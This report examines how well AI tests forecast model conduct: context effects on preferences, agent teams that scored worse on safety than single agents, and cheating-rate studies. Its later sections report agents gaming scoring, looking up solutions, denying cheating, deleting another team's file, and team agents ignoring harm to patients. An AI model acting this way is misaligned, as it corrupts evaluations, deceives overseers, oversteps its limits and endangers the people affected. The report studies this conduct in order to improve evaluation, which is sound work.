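Both figures can be true because the correlation depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between curing Alzheimer's disease and owing $10,000. Suppose the 50 outcomes formed five groups of ten, and two contexts ranked the groups in the same order but reversed the order within every group. Every outcome would change rank, but the correlation would still be 0.92. A correlation of 0.96 is possible even if every outcome moves four places, and the average movement in the study was 2.5 places.

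The 60.8% is also a generous count, because it includes every outcome whose rank changes significantly between any two of the five contexts. When Trhlik and colleagues counted each outcome separately in each of the ten pairs of contexts, 21.9% of the changes were significant.

A test in one context therefore predicts fairly well whether a model will put a human life above a small sum of money in another context, but it poorly predicts closer choices, some of which matter a great deal. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

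Checking whether a model answers reworded questions consistently would not reveal this. In a related experiment on preferences between countries, changing the context significantly altered one Llama model's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. Sonnet 4.6, the model most sensitive to context, was also one of the more capable, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to show that capability makes preferences less stable, but these results give no reason to assume that it makes them more stable.

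Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted. A model that chooses differently in a school essay may only be writing what suits a school essay. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are more direct evidence of what the models write than of what they would do with real money or real patients.

The contexts also changed how the models ranked. In another experiment, nine models wrote about 100 topics in each context, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. None of the rankings stayed the same in every context. Agreement between contexts averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). But most gaps between models were tiny, so these changes in rank would seldom matter to a user.

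### When one agent becomes a team

Developers usually test a model's conduct by giving a task to a single copy, but many companies now use teams of agents that divide the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team may act less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients and sending the other 73 home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one goal to meet the other. In a second task, they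 built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. The table shows the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

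| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Differences of this size can easily change a ranking. For a Mythos team to catch more sepsis cases than a Sonnet team, a single Mythos agent would have to be more than 58 points ahead of a single Sonnet agent. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that nobody can forecast what a team will do from tests of single agents, and that a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

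The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. An agent working alone usually tested the whole program, noticed that it missed patients, and fixed it. Agents in a team were less likely to test the whole program, and those that noticed harm more often ignored it or left it to others. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm, and tried to fix it.

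This adjustment is only suggestive. Another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

Experiments that changed the teams provide better evidence. Having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system often did. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager, and it brought teams close to the single agents' level in most cases. The harness can therefore change a model's conduct as well as its score, in this case through how it assigns responsibility. All the models came from one developer, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

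### Ranking models by how often they cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

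The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan averages the cheating rates over all of them. These are the rates for eight of the 20 models, some of them from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
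| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Ranking models by cheating rate gives a different order from ranking them by capability, at least near the top. Four OpenAI models cheated less than Fable 5.2, but they are probably not all more capable, since Fable beat even Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Astra led with the Provider Adapter, so whether the two rankings agree on this pair depends on the harness. A model's developer seems to predict its cheating rate better than its capability does, since the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI or Anthropic models. Google's models, however, range from 8% to 63%.

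The small differences at the top also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. With 25 scenarios, cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario adds 0.8 points to a model's cheating rate, which is Astra's entire score. A single scenario in which Fable nearly always cheated and Astra never did could explain the whole gap between them. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to explain this way.

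Other tests have found much more cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. Cheating can distort a capability ranking too, because a model that cheats often may place above a more capable one that doesn't.

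Kouremetis also tested the models under a prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, so one extra case of cheating raises its rate by 4.3 points, and some of these four increases may be due to chance. Even so, a cheating rate measured under one set of instructions is a poor estimate of the rate under another.

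Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that cheating on unimportant tasks is a warning about important ones. Anthropic research mentioned by InternetUA gives this some support, as models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. A high rate on Gray Swan's test is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, but a low rate is less informative because the model may never have met the situation that would lead it to cheat.

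### What evidence each forecast needs

A model's average performance is the easiest thing to forecast, provided that testers can sample from the work it will do. If a model succeeds on 320 of 400 randomly chosen tasks, its estimated success rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points. The true rate is probably between 76% and 84%. This forecast doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it stops being reliable if the work changes.

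Forecasting which of two models will do better may take more data than forecasting how well one will do. If their true success rates are 80% and 77%, testers need about 1,500 tasks per model before the gap is twice its standard error. Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because some of the luck then affects both equally. But models can keep their ranking even when a change makes their earlier average scores inaccurate forecasts, as most image classifiers did on new photographs. A forecaster can rely on this only after seeing similar models keep their ranking through similar changes.

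Estimating the rate of rare events takes far more evidence. After 300 runs without an incident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a model with that rate would still cause about 100 incidents in a million runs. These figures assume that the tests resemble the deployment and that nobody is trying to cause an incident. If someone might try, testers should deliberately search for failures, since KataGo's results in ordinary play didn't show how easily an adversary could beat it.

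A forecast's reliability also depends on whether the new case lies among those already tested (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Random samples of familiar work are enough to test interpolation. To test extrapolation, testers can hide the most unusual cases while they build the forecast, then check it against them. When Zhou and colleagues hid whole benchmarks, ADeLe lost some accuracy but remained useful. But this check is limited by which cases are hidden, so success on an unfamiliar exam doesn't show that the method would work for a team of agents running a warehouse.

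Ability and conduct require different tests. To test ability, testers should give a model good tools, clear instructions and several attempts. One genuine success can be enough to show that the model has the ability, but a single honest run shows very little about whether it will cheat. To forecast conduct, testers need many runs under the instructions, permissions and division of work that the model will have in use, including situations where cheating or ignoring a problem would be easier.

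The hardest forecasts involve rare misconduct in a setting that no test resembles. A hospital can't learn from a leaderboard whether a team of agents will ever hide a serious error, and it can't wait for 30,000 trial runs on real patients. It can start with a small deployment in which people check every decision, and give the agents more freedom as their record grows. Each step goes only slightly beyond conditions in which the hospital has already watched them work.
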